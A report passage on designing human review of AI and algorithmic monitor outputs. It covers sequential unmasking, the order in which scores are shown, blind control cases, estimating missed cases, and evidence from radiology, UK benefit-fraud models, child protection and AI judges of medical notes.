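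The early version, sequential unmasking, dates from 2008 and concerned DNA. Examiners analyse the crime-scene sample and record their findings before seeing the suspect's profile. They can then change their analysis freely, provided they document the changes. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) argues that this is too permissive, because documenting a biased change makes it visible but doesn't prevent it. The paper's version, linear sequential unmasking, also limits the changes. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or allow examiners to add features but not delete any.

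The limit on revisions could also depend on confidence. An examiner who was unsure at first can easily justify a revision. If the examiner was certain but changes their mind after seeing the suspect's print, the change needs closer scrutiny, and the laboratory might ask another examiner for a blind review or forbid the change. If an examiner has many low-confidence judgements about a mark, several examiners might analyse it independently and agree on its features before any of them sees the suspect's print.

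Most of this would work in a review queue. If a reviewer is certain that a claim is honest, sees a score of 0.9 and then upholds the flag, the claim could go to a colleague who has not seen the score. Forbidding reviewers from changing their minds would be harder to defend, because an accurate score is evidence about the claim, whereas a suspect's print can't show what is in the crime-scene mark.

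In 2021, Dror and Kukucka extended the method to forensic work that does not involve comparing two samples, such as pathology. Their version, LSU-E, orders information by three criteria, which Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, define as follows:

- biasing power is how strongly the information might push the examiner towards a particular conclusion
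- objectivity is how little its meaning depends on the beliefs and knowledge of the person reading it
- relevance is how essential it is to the task

Examiners start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information, and never receive information irrelevant to the task. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a pathologist, who should examine the body before learning anything else about the death.

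Quigley-McBride and colleagues provide a worksheet on which laboratories rate each item from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst. Some of their own ratings are:

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Rankings and other output from a fingerprint database | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision on the same material | 4 | 3 | 5 |
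| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The database output is the item most like a monitor's score. Its rating of 4 for biasing power relies on the fingerprint experiments described earlier, in which rank had an uneven effect, so it is better read as a cautious judgement than as a measurement.

For a benefit claim, these rules suggest showing the reviewer the claimant's documents first, then the records of earlier claims, then any passage the model has highlighted, and finally the score. The criteria can conflict. A calibrated probability is relevant and has a clear meaning, which are reasons to show it early, but it can also bias the reviewer, which is a reason to show it late. The risk of bias should take priority here, because reviewers can't forget a score they have seen, and it can still be shown to them later.

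### Experiments that reversed the order

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of a particular disease. An AI gave a percentage for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start, and eight saw it only after a provisional reading. The researchers took the majority view of at least ten other radiologists as the right answer.

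| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only for findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

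Judging first made the radiologists rely a little less on the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy changed little. With so few participants, the small differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The evidence of anchoring is stronger, and much of it was on the flag. Radiologists who saw the output at once were about 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding if its score was just high enough to be flagged. For those who had judged first, the increase was 11 points.

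The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, including about 5 percent of those on which they and the AI disagreed. This was probably too few. Each finding was either present or absent, so in every disagreement exactly one side was right. The AI was correct on about 94 percent of all findings and these radiologists on about 90 percent, and they initially disagreed on roughly 12 percent. These figures imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of the disagreements.

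Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found nearly the opposite problem. They modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials see its rating first and then confirm or modify it. They disagree with it 3.2 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. This doesn't prove that officials defer to the system, since many of its other ratings may be correct. Modifying a rating also takes more effort than confirming it, because another person has to approve the change.

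In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI gave its own rating, which was wrong in the last case. About half the participants confirmed or modified the AI's rating before giving their own verdict, and the rest gave a verdict first.

In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2 percent of those who had not yet seen its rating gave the right verdict, compared with 36.8 percent of those who had. After the first group saw the rating, their accuracy fell to 43.2 percent, compared with 34.2 percent for the other group at the same step, a difference that could easily be chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. Participants rated guilt more accurately before they saw a wrong rating, but once the AI's rating was on screen, the two groups did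 equally well. About 30 percent of each group got all three of the AI's wrong cases right.

The AI's wrong rating mostly made people unsure, and few adopted it. Of the 74 participants in the first experiment who had judged first, 32 gave the right answer after the reveal, 10 endorsed the AI's wrong one, and the remaining 32 settled on "medium". In a fraud queue, that uncertainty might lead to an unnecessary investigation rather than a false accusation.

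The two studies may disagree because the final answer was collected differently. The radiologists' own findings stayed on the screen, and changing one took a deliberate step. Agudo and colleagues instead asked participants to confirm or modify the AI's rating, which made the AI's answer the default even for people who had just given their own. The studies also differ in subject and in the participants' expertise, so this explanation is only plausible. Still, starting the last step from the reviewer's own verdict takes no extra effort and seems likely to protect that verdict.

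*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reported more encouraging results from a trial with doctors. The 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, a model that was already several years old. They had to suggest diagnoses, weigh the evidence for each and choose the next steps. One group of 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while the other 43 answered first. Both groups then received a comparison of the two analyses, with criticisms of each.

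Doctors who answered first scored 75 percent before consulting the AI and 82 percent after. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent, and the AI alone averaged 87 percent. The trial was too small to show whether the three-point gap between the two groups was real. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI first did 8.9 percent better, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

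Part of that advantage may come from a flaw in how the AI gave its second opinion. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis, which was supposed to be independent, included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor had gone first and 3 percent of the time when the AI had. If a monitor computes its score before the review, the reviewer's verdict can't influence it. If the reviewer consults a chatbot, the software should have the model finish its analysis before showing it the reviewer's verdict.

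Order has also mattered in less specialised tasks. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), 130 people solved brain teasers with or without ChatGPT. Those who had to attempt an answer before using it did better than those who had it from the start or not at all. They also sent it more prompts. The doctors who answered first, by contrast, were less likely than the other doctors to ask the AI any further questions. A first attempt may help people who are stuck ask better questions, but people who think they already know the answer may have less to ask.

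### An alert that appears only after a miss

Germany's breast screening programme has used a form of sequential reveal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and each could choose whether to use software with AI support. At least one radiologist used it for 260,739 of the women.

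The software includes a "safety net" for the 1.5 percent of examinations that the AI identifies as most suspicious. The radiologist first reads these examinations without being told which they are. An alert appears only if the radiologist calls one of them normal. It marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist has to accept or reject the alert.

| Stage | Examinations | Share of the previous stage |
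|---|---|---|
| Read with AI support | 260,739 | |
| Suspicious enough for an alert | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist said normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled for further tests | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer found | 204 | 38% |

The alert appeared about once in every 117 examinations, and one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. These 204 cancers were 12 percent of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed them. That may be slightly too strong, since another radiologist also read each examination and could have flagged some of the same cases.

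Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. Finding out will require long-term follow-up, as it will for the flags that the Stockholm panels dismissed.

Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, after statistical adjustment, and recalled about the same share of women. The difference can't all be attributed to the alert, because PRAIM was not a randomised trial and the software also tagged examinations that the AI classified as clearly normal. Some radiologists read those in the AI software and then switched to another program for the rest, which is one reason the researchers had to adjust the results.

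The "normal" tags also kept the readings from being fully blind, because radiologists could see the tags in their worklist before opening an examination. Radiologists found cancer in about 1.6 percent of the untagged examinations in the AI group and in 0.01 percent of the tagged ones, so a missing tag was a considerable hint even though the alert stayed hidden. Showing the tags saves time, since the median reading took 16 seconds for tagged examinations and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. But a designer who wants an independent first judgment on every case would have to hide the tags too.

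This kind of alert corrects only misses. If a radiologist wrongly calls a healthy scan suspicious, the software doesn't prompt a second look. This suits cancer screening, where further tests can correct a false alarm. In a fraud queue, where a false alarm may stop someone's benefits, the software should also prompt a second look when a reviewer upholds a case the model scored low.

### Grading before or after seeing the machine's grades

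People who grade AI systems face the same choice. Developers increasingly use one language model as a judge to score another's answers, and they need human grades to check whether the judge is any good. Two projects from 2026 collected those grades in different ways.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 615 questions from business-school cases, with a language model as the judge. For some of the questions, three trained annotators each wrote a marking scheme and graded the answers before seeing any automated scheme or score. This takes a lot of work, but it rules out copying as the reason for any agreement between the annotators and the judge.

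*Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, for testing chatbots such as one that answers staff questions about finance. The tool shows reviewers a language model's suggested labels and highlighted claims from the start, so they audit suggestions instead of labelling from scratch. To limit automation bias, reviewers must choose a label themselves and can't just approve or reject the suggestion. In a pilot, five of the six people who answered a questionnaire said the tool made evaluation more efficient, but the pilot did not compare the accuracy of labels made with and without suggestions.

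Making reviewers choose a label is a sensible precaution, because agreeing with the AI then takes about as much effort as disagreeing. But they can still choose the label they have just seen, and the tool then uses their labels to determine which AI judges are reliable enough to score answers automatically. Suppose a judge is right about 70 of 100 answers. Reviewers who worked blind and made no mistakes would agree with it 70 percent of the time. If they saw its labels and adopted 10 of the 30 wrong ones, they would agree with it 80 percent of the time, and the judge would look more reliable than it is.

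Showing people the judge's labels is reasonable when the aim is to find a chatbot's faults quickly, but people should grade first when the aim is to find out whether the judge can be trusted. A team that can't do this for every answer could hide the labels on a random sample and use only that sample to assess the judge.

### Do reviewers cling to their first answer?

Other reviewers changed their minds much more often than the veterinary radiologists did. In PRAIM, radiologists accepted 48 percent of the alerts they saw. In the trial with American doctors, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12 after the doctors consulted the AI.

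How the software presented the disagreement may explain some of the difference. The veterinary software marked its flags among 33 findings, and radiologists did not have to respond to them. In PRAIM, a single alert showed where to look and required an answer. The doctors received written criticisms of their reasoning. Designers who worry that reviewers will be stubborn should therefore make them respond to each disagreement.

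Asking for a reason only when reviewers change their verdict could make them more stubborn, because keeping the verdict would be less work. It would be fairer to ask for a reason whenever the reviewer and the model disagree, whether the reviewer then keeps the verdict or changes it. Fogliato and colleagues suggest something similar for critical findings on which the AI is confident.

Reviewers sometimes revise a judgement for reasons other than the score. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10 percent of the time. To estimate how many revisions the score causes, an organisation can sometimes ask reviewers to look again without showing them the score, and compare how often they revise with and without it.

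### Does it take longer?

The extra time seems modest. The two groups of veterinary radiologists averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image, although individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. The American doctors averaged 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did, a gap of 9 percent that may be due to chance. The gap grew to 15 percent after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

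Showing the output only when it conflicts with the reviewer's first verdict saves most of this time. Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with a safety-net alert, about 70 seconds more than on those with neither a tag nor an alert. But alerts appeared in fewer than 1 percent of examinations, so the extra time added only about 0.6 seconds to the average reading.

Judging first may also feel slower than it is. The veterinary radiologists rated how much the AI sped up their work on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave it 4.2 when they saw its output immediately and 2.5 when they had to judge first. Staff may therefore resist the procedure even if it barely slows them down.

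### Does the first verdict become careless?

Reviewers who know that they will get a second chance might rush their first verdict, which would undermine the procedure because a careless verdict is of little use even if it is independent. There is little evidence on whether this happens. The American doctors' unaided answers averaged 75 percent. In an earlier study with the same cases and scoring, doctors who worked without AI and had no second chance scored a median of 74 percent. This suggests that the doctors who had a second chance still tried the first time, but the two studies tested different doctors, and those with a second chance knew that researchers would grade their first answers.

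PRAIM doesn't settle the question either. Radiologists initially called 56 percent of the AI's most suspicious examinations normal. That doesn't show they were careless, because most of the alerts did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, and the study gives no matching figure for radiologists who worked without the safety net.

An organisation can test for carelessness by randomly assigning some reviewers to a queue where the score never appears, then comparing their verdicts with everyone else's first verdicts. It can discourage carelessness by assessing staff on their first verdicts as well as their final ones. It can also withhold the score on a random share of cases and treat the first verdict as final, so that reviewers can't tell in advance when they will get a second look.

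## Mixing flagged cases with unflagged ones

When a queue holds only flagged cases, a case's presence in it reveals that the case was flagged, even if the screen doesn't show the flag. To prevent this, the software adds unflagged cases, called control cases, in random order and presents them in the same way as the rest.

Controls can also show an organisation what its monitor missed, which may be their more important use. If it reviews only flagged cases, it never learns about these misses. Reviewers can find some of them by also judging a random sample of unflagged cases.

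### How many controls it takes

In the earlier example, a monitor scanned 100,000 cases and flagged 1,000, of which 100 were bad. Another 99 bad cases were among the 99,000 it did not flag. The table shows how the queue changes as the organisation adds random controls.

| Controls added | Share of the queue that is flagged | Share of the queue that is truly bad | Bad controls expected |
|---|---|---|---|
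| 0 | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| 200 | 83% | 8.4% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 5.1% | 1 |
| 9,000 | 10% | 1.1% | 9 |

Adding only a few unflagged cases does little to hide which cases the AI flagged. If reviewers get 1,000 flagged cases and 200 unflagged ones, a reviewer who assumes that every case is flagged is right five times out of six. With 1,000 unflagged cases, that assumption is right only half the time, but reviewers have twice as much work as they would with the flagged cases alone.

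Even then, being in the queue is informative. A case in the half-and-half queue is about 25 times as likely to be bad as one picked at random, so a reviewer who assumed the 0.2 percent base rate would be far too lenient. The organisation can tell reviewers that about one case in 20 is bad, since this doesn't reveal which cases the monitor picked.

Controls also have to look like flagged cases. If the monitor mostly flags large claims and most controls are small ones, reviewers will soon work out which are which. Drawing some controls from just below the threshold helps, because those cases resemble the flagged ones. To check whether reviewers can tell the two apart, the organisation can ask them after each verdict whether they think the monitor flagged the case, and use their answers to calculate the blinding index described earlier.

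Mixing in controls can also harm the people whose cases are used. Of 1,000 random controls in the example, 999 are harmless. If reviewers wrongly judge 10 percent of harmless cases to be bad, the controls add about 100 wrong verdicts and catch at most one or two more bad cases. A colleague who knows which cases are controls could arrange a second, independent check before anyone acts on those verdicts. An extra reading of an existing scan takes only time, but investigating a family at home is much harder to justify when nothing suggests a problem.

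### Universal Credit advances

The British benefits department described at the start of the report uses controls for both purposes. It previously required face-to-face appointments before it paid claimants an advance. After applications moved online, the National Audit Office, which audits the British government, reported about 100,000 fraudulent claims for advances over 18 months. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to Parliament from the department's most senior official, puts their value at £100 million to £150 million. The department then introduced several controls, including the model, which has been in use since 2021.

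The Department for Work and Pensions says it mixes control requests with high-risk ones to "mitigate against human bias". According to its July 2025 fairness assessment, the department sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. It does this to guard against confirmation bias and to monitor false negatives, the frauds that the model failed to flag.

The department has published this arrangement, so its staff can read about it, but that needn't spoil the blinding. If there are enough controls, employees can know that a model refers some requests without knowing which ones.

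#### What "3 times more effective" means

The Department for Work and Pensions says the model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random control group. The figure in its statistical annex is 2.9. It compares the share of high-risk requests that staff found fraudulent with the share found fraudulent in a sample made up of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions".

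If this means that half the sample was high-risk and every request counted equally, the figure is impossible. A sample that is half high-risk must have at least half the fraud rate of the high-risk group, so the ratio couldn't exceed 2. The department presumably either reweighted the sample to represent all requests or drew the same fraction from each group. On that reading, the ratio has a useful property:

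share of bad cases caught = ratio × share of cases flagged

The monitor in the worked example has a ratio of about 50 and flags 1 percent of cases, so it catches about 50 percent of the bad ones. A monitor with a ratio of 2.9 that flagged 1 percent would catch about 3 percent.

The department doesn't publish how many requests the model flags, but other figures allow a rough guess. Schofield says staff rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, or about 2,300 a year. If staff reject one flagged request in ten, the model would flag about 23,000 requests a year, or 1.7 percent of the 1.4 million advances, and would catch about 5 percent of the requests that staff would reject if they saw them all. The share caught would be about 2 percent if staff reject one flagged request in five, and about 10 percent if they reject one in 20.

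The model may be better than this suggests. The department counts a referral as correct if an employee refused the advance, and employees make mistakes. Most requests in the random sample are honest, so wrongly refusing some of them raises the apparent fraud rate there and lowers the ratio. The department also has other controls that stop some frauds. But whether or not these points hold, the model does not refer most of the requests that staff would refuse.

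#### Who gets flagged

The fairness assessment compares how often the model flagged different groups with how often staff then refused the advance. In the table, a value of 1 means a group had the same rate as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Rate of being flagged | Rate of refusal once flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
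| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The figures for people aged 66 and over are unreliable because they come from only 0.1 percent of the data. The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are more troubling, because the model flagged this group almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and its flags were correct at only a little over half the rate for the younger group. The department conceded that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups and promised to retrain it.

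It also counts the result for non-UK nationals as a reason to retrain, because the model flagged them more than twice as often as UK nationals but staff refused them at about the same rate. Similar refusal rates are weaker evidence of a fault than the falling rates among older claimants, because they mean a flag was about as reliable for both groups. In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, closed an inquiry into the model without further action. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA was satisfied by classified evidence that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. A model can still flag one nationality more often because of other features of the claim.

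The model flagged couples almost as often as single claimants, but its flags on couples were right only a quarter as often. The department calls this result good because the model flagged couples less often and staff also refused them less often, though it looks more like over-flagging than the result for non-UK nationals does.

These comparisons are more credible because the staff didn't know which requests the model had flagged. If they had known, they might have refused more requests from the groups the model flagged more often, which would have made the model look fairer than it was. But staff could still see a claimant's age or nationality in the file, and hiding the flag doesn't stop any prejudice of their own from affecting their decisions.

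Blinding reviewers also does not undo the effect of being flagged. When the model flags an honest claimant whom staff then approve, the median payment arrives a day later. If staff also wrongly refuse a few honest requests, a group that the model flags twice as often will face about twice as many wrongful refusals, even if staff treat every request alike.

#### What remains secret or untested

*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the department withheld information from 17 fields of its transparency record, covering the model's architecture, its data, and the frequency and scale of its use. The department relies on an exemption for information that could hamper the prevention of crime, since the details might help fraudsters. That is a plausible reason to hide the model's inputs, but it is less obvious how fraudsters would benefit from knowing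 the refusal rate among controls, which would let outsiders estimate how much fraud the model misses.

Neither the fairness assessment nor the transparency record reports a test of the blinding. Their comparisons measure the model's performance, so they can't show whether staff would have refused more or fewer advances if they had seen the flags. To find out, the department would have to show the flag on a random selection of requests, as in the test described earlier. It could also ask staff to guess which requests were flagged.

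After a three-year investigation with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People, Foxglove found a similar arrangement in another of the department's systems. That algorithm gives benefit claimants a risk score. Caseworkers receive a randomised mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases and never see the scores. Foxglove concludes that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of the review. This is probably right about how each caseworker decides, though Foxglove relied on the department's account and did not run an experiment. If high-scoring cases are overrepresented in the mix, the algorithm still affects who is reviewed.

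The department may soon face the same choice on a larger scale. In October 2026 it told Parliament that it does not use machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to help choose existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

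### Estimating what the monitor missed

Reviewers can also use the controls that disguise the flags to estimate how many bad cases the monitor missed. If they find one bad case among 1,000 random controls, the best estimate is that 0.1 percent of the 99,000 unflagged cases are bad, or 99 cases. That matches the true number in the worked example, but an estimate based on one case is very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 550 missed cases. Since the monitor caught 100 bad cases, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 15 to 97 percent.

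There is also a 37 percent chance that the controls will include no bad cases. That result would still be consistent with up to about 365 missed cases. With 9,000 controls, nine of them bad, the range narrows to roughly 45 to 190 missed cases. An organisation can reach a similar number of controls by adding 1,000 a month and pooling the results over most of a year, as long as neither the monitor nor the cases change much in that time.

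These ranges assume that every verdict is correct. Even a modest rate of false alarms would make the estimate far too high. If reviewers wrongly uphold 10 percent of harmless cases, they will uphold about 100 of the 1,000 controls, which would raise the estimate from 99 missed cases to almost 10,000. An organisation therefore needs a second, independent check on every control that a reviewer upholds. It also has to allow for bad controls that reviewers dismiss. If reviewers catch only 60 percent of bad cases, the organisation should divide the number of confirmed ones by 0.6.

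#### Sampling near the threshold

Bad cases that the monitor missed often score just below its threshold, so sampling heavily there can be more efficient. Suppose that 5,000 of the unflagged cases scored just below the threshold and contain 90 of the 99 missed cases, while the other 94,000 contain only nine. If the organisation reviews 500 cases from each group, it can expect to find about nine missed cases in the first group and probably none in the second.

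| Unflagged cases | Number | Reviewed | Bad cases found | Cases that each reviewed one represents | Estimated missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 5,000 | 500 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| All the rest | 94,000 | 500 | 0 | 188 | 0 |
| Total | 99,000 | 1,000 | 9 | | 90 |

The organisation has to reweight the results, because it reviewed one case in ten near the threshold and one in 188 elsewhere. Each bad case therefore counts for the number of cases it represents:

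estimated missed cases = sum over the groups of (bad cases found × cases in group ÷ cases reviewed)

Without the weights, nine bad cases in 1,000 would give an estimate of 891 missed cases, which is nine times too many. With the weights, the typical error is about 50 cases, compared with about 99 for a simple random sample of the same size. The organisation would need about four times as many controls to do as well with simple random sampling.

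Most of this improvement comes from the cases near the threshold. Finding nine bad cases in a sample of 500 of these gives a range of about 40 to 170 missed. Among the rest, there could still be almost 700 missed cases even if a sample of 500 contains none. The method helps much less if more of the missed cases have low scores. If only 60 of the 99 missed cases had been near the threshold, an even split would have made little difference to the typical error.

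A monitor trained on familiar frauds may give a new kind of fraud a very low score, and a sample from just below the threshold would miss it. The organisation should therefore draw some controls from the whole range of scores, even though reviewers will find nothing in most of them.

#### Below-threshold testing in banks

Banks use near-threshold sampling to test their money laundering detection systems. The software raises an alert when a pattern of transactions exceeds a limit, such as a certain amount of cash in a week. To test the limit, investigators examine a sample of activity that fell just below it. If much of that activity is suspicious, the limit is too high.

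The test is useful only if the bank acts on the results. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury, penalised U.S. Bank in 2018 for capping the number of alerts to suit its staffing. The bank's own tests had found that, over a year, between 30 and 80 percent of the sampled activity below the limits led to a suspicious-activity report. The bank stopped the tests instead of lowering the limits.

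A rate that high just below the threshold means that the bank set the threshold by how many cases its staff had time to review, and that it lies well inside the suspicious range. But a suspicious-activity report is an investigator's opinion, and banks seldom learn whether a crime took place. Investigators may judge a case more leniently if they know it fell below the threshold, or more harshly if they know the test is meant to justify lowering it. Mixing these cases with ordinary alerts, without labels, would make the result more trustworthy.

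### When verdicts become the monitor's report card

Organisations commonly judge a monitor by how often reviewers uphold its flags. If the reviewers saw the flags, this measure has incorporation bias, because the monitor's output influenced the verdicts used to evaluate it.

The example from the previous section shows how large the error can be. Reviewers upheld 150 of the 1,000 flagged cases before seeing the score and 255 after. Suppose they also judge 1,000 random controls, and uphold about 10 percent of them when working blind but only 2 percent when the screen shows "low risk".

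| | Reviewers don't see the output | Reviewers see the output |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases upheld | 15% | 25.5% |
| Controls upheld | 10% | 2% |
| Apparent advantage of a flagged case | 1.5 times | 13 times |

A manager who compared the two columns might conclude that the monitor had improved enormously, when the only change was that reviewers could see its output. The blind result is also inaccurate. A flagged case is about 100 times as likely to be bad as a control (10 percent against 0.1 percent), but the reviewers' own false alarms hide most of that difference. Blinding keeps the flags from inflating the monitor's measured performance, but an accurate measurement also requires accurate verdicts from the reviewers.

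The error can grow if the organisation retrains the monitor on the verdicts. Suppose a monitor wrongly gives self-employed claimants high scores. Reviewers see the scores and uphold more of those cases. The records then show more fraud among the self-employed, and the retrained monitor raises their scores further. Hiding the scores breaks this loop because reviewers then have no reason to be harsher on high-scoring cases.

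Blinding does not prevent another feedback loop, which arises when the organisation retrains its monitor on review results. Reviewers judge only the cases they receive. If the organisation records all the others as honest, it mislabels the 99 bad cases the monitor missed, and the retrained monitor will keep missing similar ones. Random controls correct this by providing verdicts on cases the monitor did not flag. An organisation that retrains its monitor therefore needs both blinding and controls, and it needs to give the retraining data the same weights it uses to estimate missed cases.

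The Department for Work and Pensions trains its advances model on the outcomes of past requests, so it is exposed to both loops. Hiding the flags and mixing in random low-risk requests is sensible, but it does not prevent the model from learning any bias that staff already have from their refusals.

### Allegheny County's divided access

Allegheny County protects its outcome data differently, by showing the score to call screeners but not to investigators or the courts. In 2019, the county's Department of Human Services said it was considering whether to change this rule.

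The rule still appears to hold. Allegheny County DHS (2024) says that neither the assigned investigator nor any caseworker sees the score once the county has decided to investigate. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, report that nobody outside the screening process sees it, which would mean the courts don't see it either. Screeners work in a central office and investigators in regional ones, so they have little chance to talk. Families and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the scores either, according to an Associated Press report published by the Pulitzer Center.

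For the highest-risk families, screeners now see the words "High Risk Protocol" instead of a score, and the software selects an investigation by default. For some low-risk families, they see a matching notice, also without a score, and the default is the opposite. The county shows screeners the score for all other families.

The rule matters for measuring the model's accuracy, because the model predicts whether a court will remove a child from home within two years. The county argued in 2019 that this outcome is reasonably independent of its staff, since a judge decides and every party has a lawyer. But the judge sees a case only after county staff have investigated the family and asked for a removal. If those staff had known that a child scored 20, they might have looked harder for grounds, and the model would have seemed to predict a removal that its score had helped cause. Keeping the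 score from them makes the county's argument much stronger.

However, it doesn't make the outcome fully independent. A high score makes an investigation more likely, which in turn makes a removal more likely. If no one investigates a low-scoring family, its problems may never be discovered, and the model will appear to have been right.

Random controls would fix this, but they would mean investigating families only to test the model. Pennsylvania law provides a partial substitute, because the county must investigate every report that meets the state's definition of abuse. The software scores these reports too, but the score plays no part in the decision to investigate. They made up about 15 percent of the 93,650 referrals that Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed. The county can therefore see what happened to low-scoring families whom investigators visited without knowing the score. The comparison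 is imperfect because screeners use the score mainly for reports of neglect, and a model may not predict abuse and neglect equally well.

### Auditing an AI judge

The same problems arise when one model checks another's work. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, November 2026) discusses AI judges that grade medical text, such as the notes that software drafts after a patient's visit. One company's software drafts notes for more than a million visits a week, far too many for clinicians to check. A judge can act as a monitor by picking out the notes that need attention.

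Abou Mrad and colleagues want clinicians to review a random sample of the notes that the judge did not flag, without knowing its verdict. They want the review blinded because wrong suggestions greatly reduced radiologists' accuracy in the mammography experiment described earlier. The random sample is meant to catch errors that the judge doesn't detect and so can't refer. Across eight designs, judges were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. A clinician who read only the flagged notes would rarely learn that a warning to seek emergency care had been left out.

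They also want random checks on cases where the judge and a clinician agreed. Many teams send only disagreements to a further reviewer, which misses the mistakes that the judge and clinician share. Suppose both approve 900 of 1,000 notes, and 18 of those 900 omit something vital. Reviewing every disagreement would find none of the 18, while a random sample of 150 from the 900 would include three on average.

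Overall agreement is a poor substitute for such a check. In an example from the paper, a judge and clinicians agree on 90 of 100 notes, and the judge misses five unsafe ones. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the judge catches 90 percent of them. If only five are unsafe, it catches none, but agreement is still 90 percent.

A judge's mistakes can also spread without retraining. If a team tries many prompts and keeps the one the judge scores highest, it will favour prompts whose errors the judge overlooks. In one study the paper cites, a new prompt appeared to reduce unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, but the reduction was 13.1 points when measured with a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend testing each change on cases that weren't used to choose it, with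 assessors who know neither the judge's scores nor which version they are reading.

The paper makes these recommendations but doesn't test whether blinded audits find more errors than ordinary ones. Auditors who work blind also need a clear standard. The paper describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. If a team had relied on one specialist, its results would have depended as much on that person's judgment as on the AI.

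### Rare cases are easier to miss

Mixing in unflagged cases makes bad cases rarer in the queue, and people miss a larger share of what they're looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did.

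Some of these misses may be slips by people who have got used to answering "no". Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that misses of rare targets nearly disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used more realistic images of baggage and found that people missed many rare targets even when they could go back. Letting reviewers reopen a case before the software locks their verdict is easy and should help a little.

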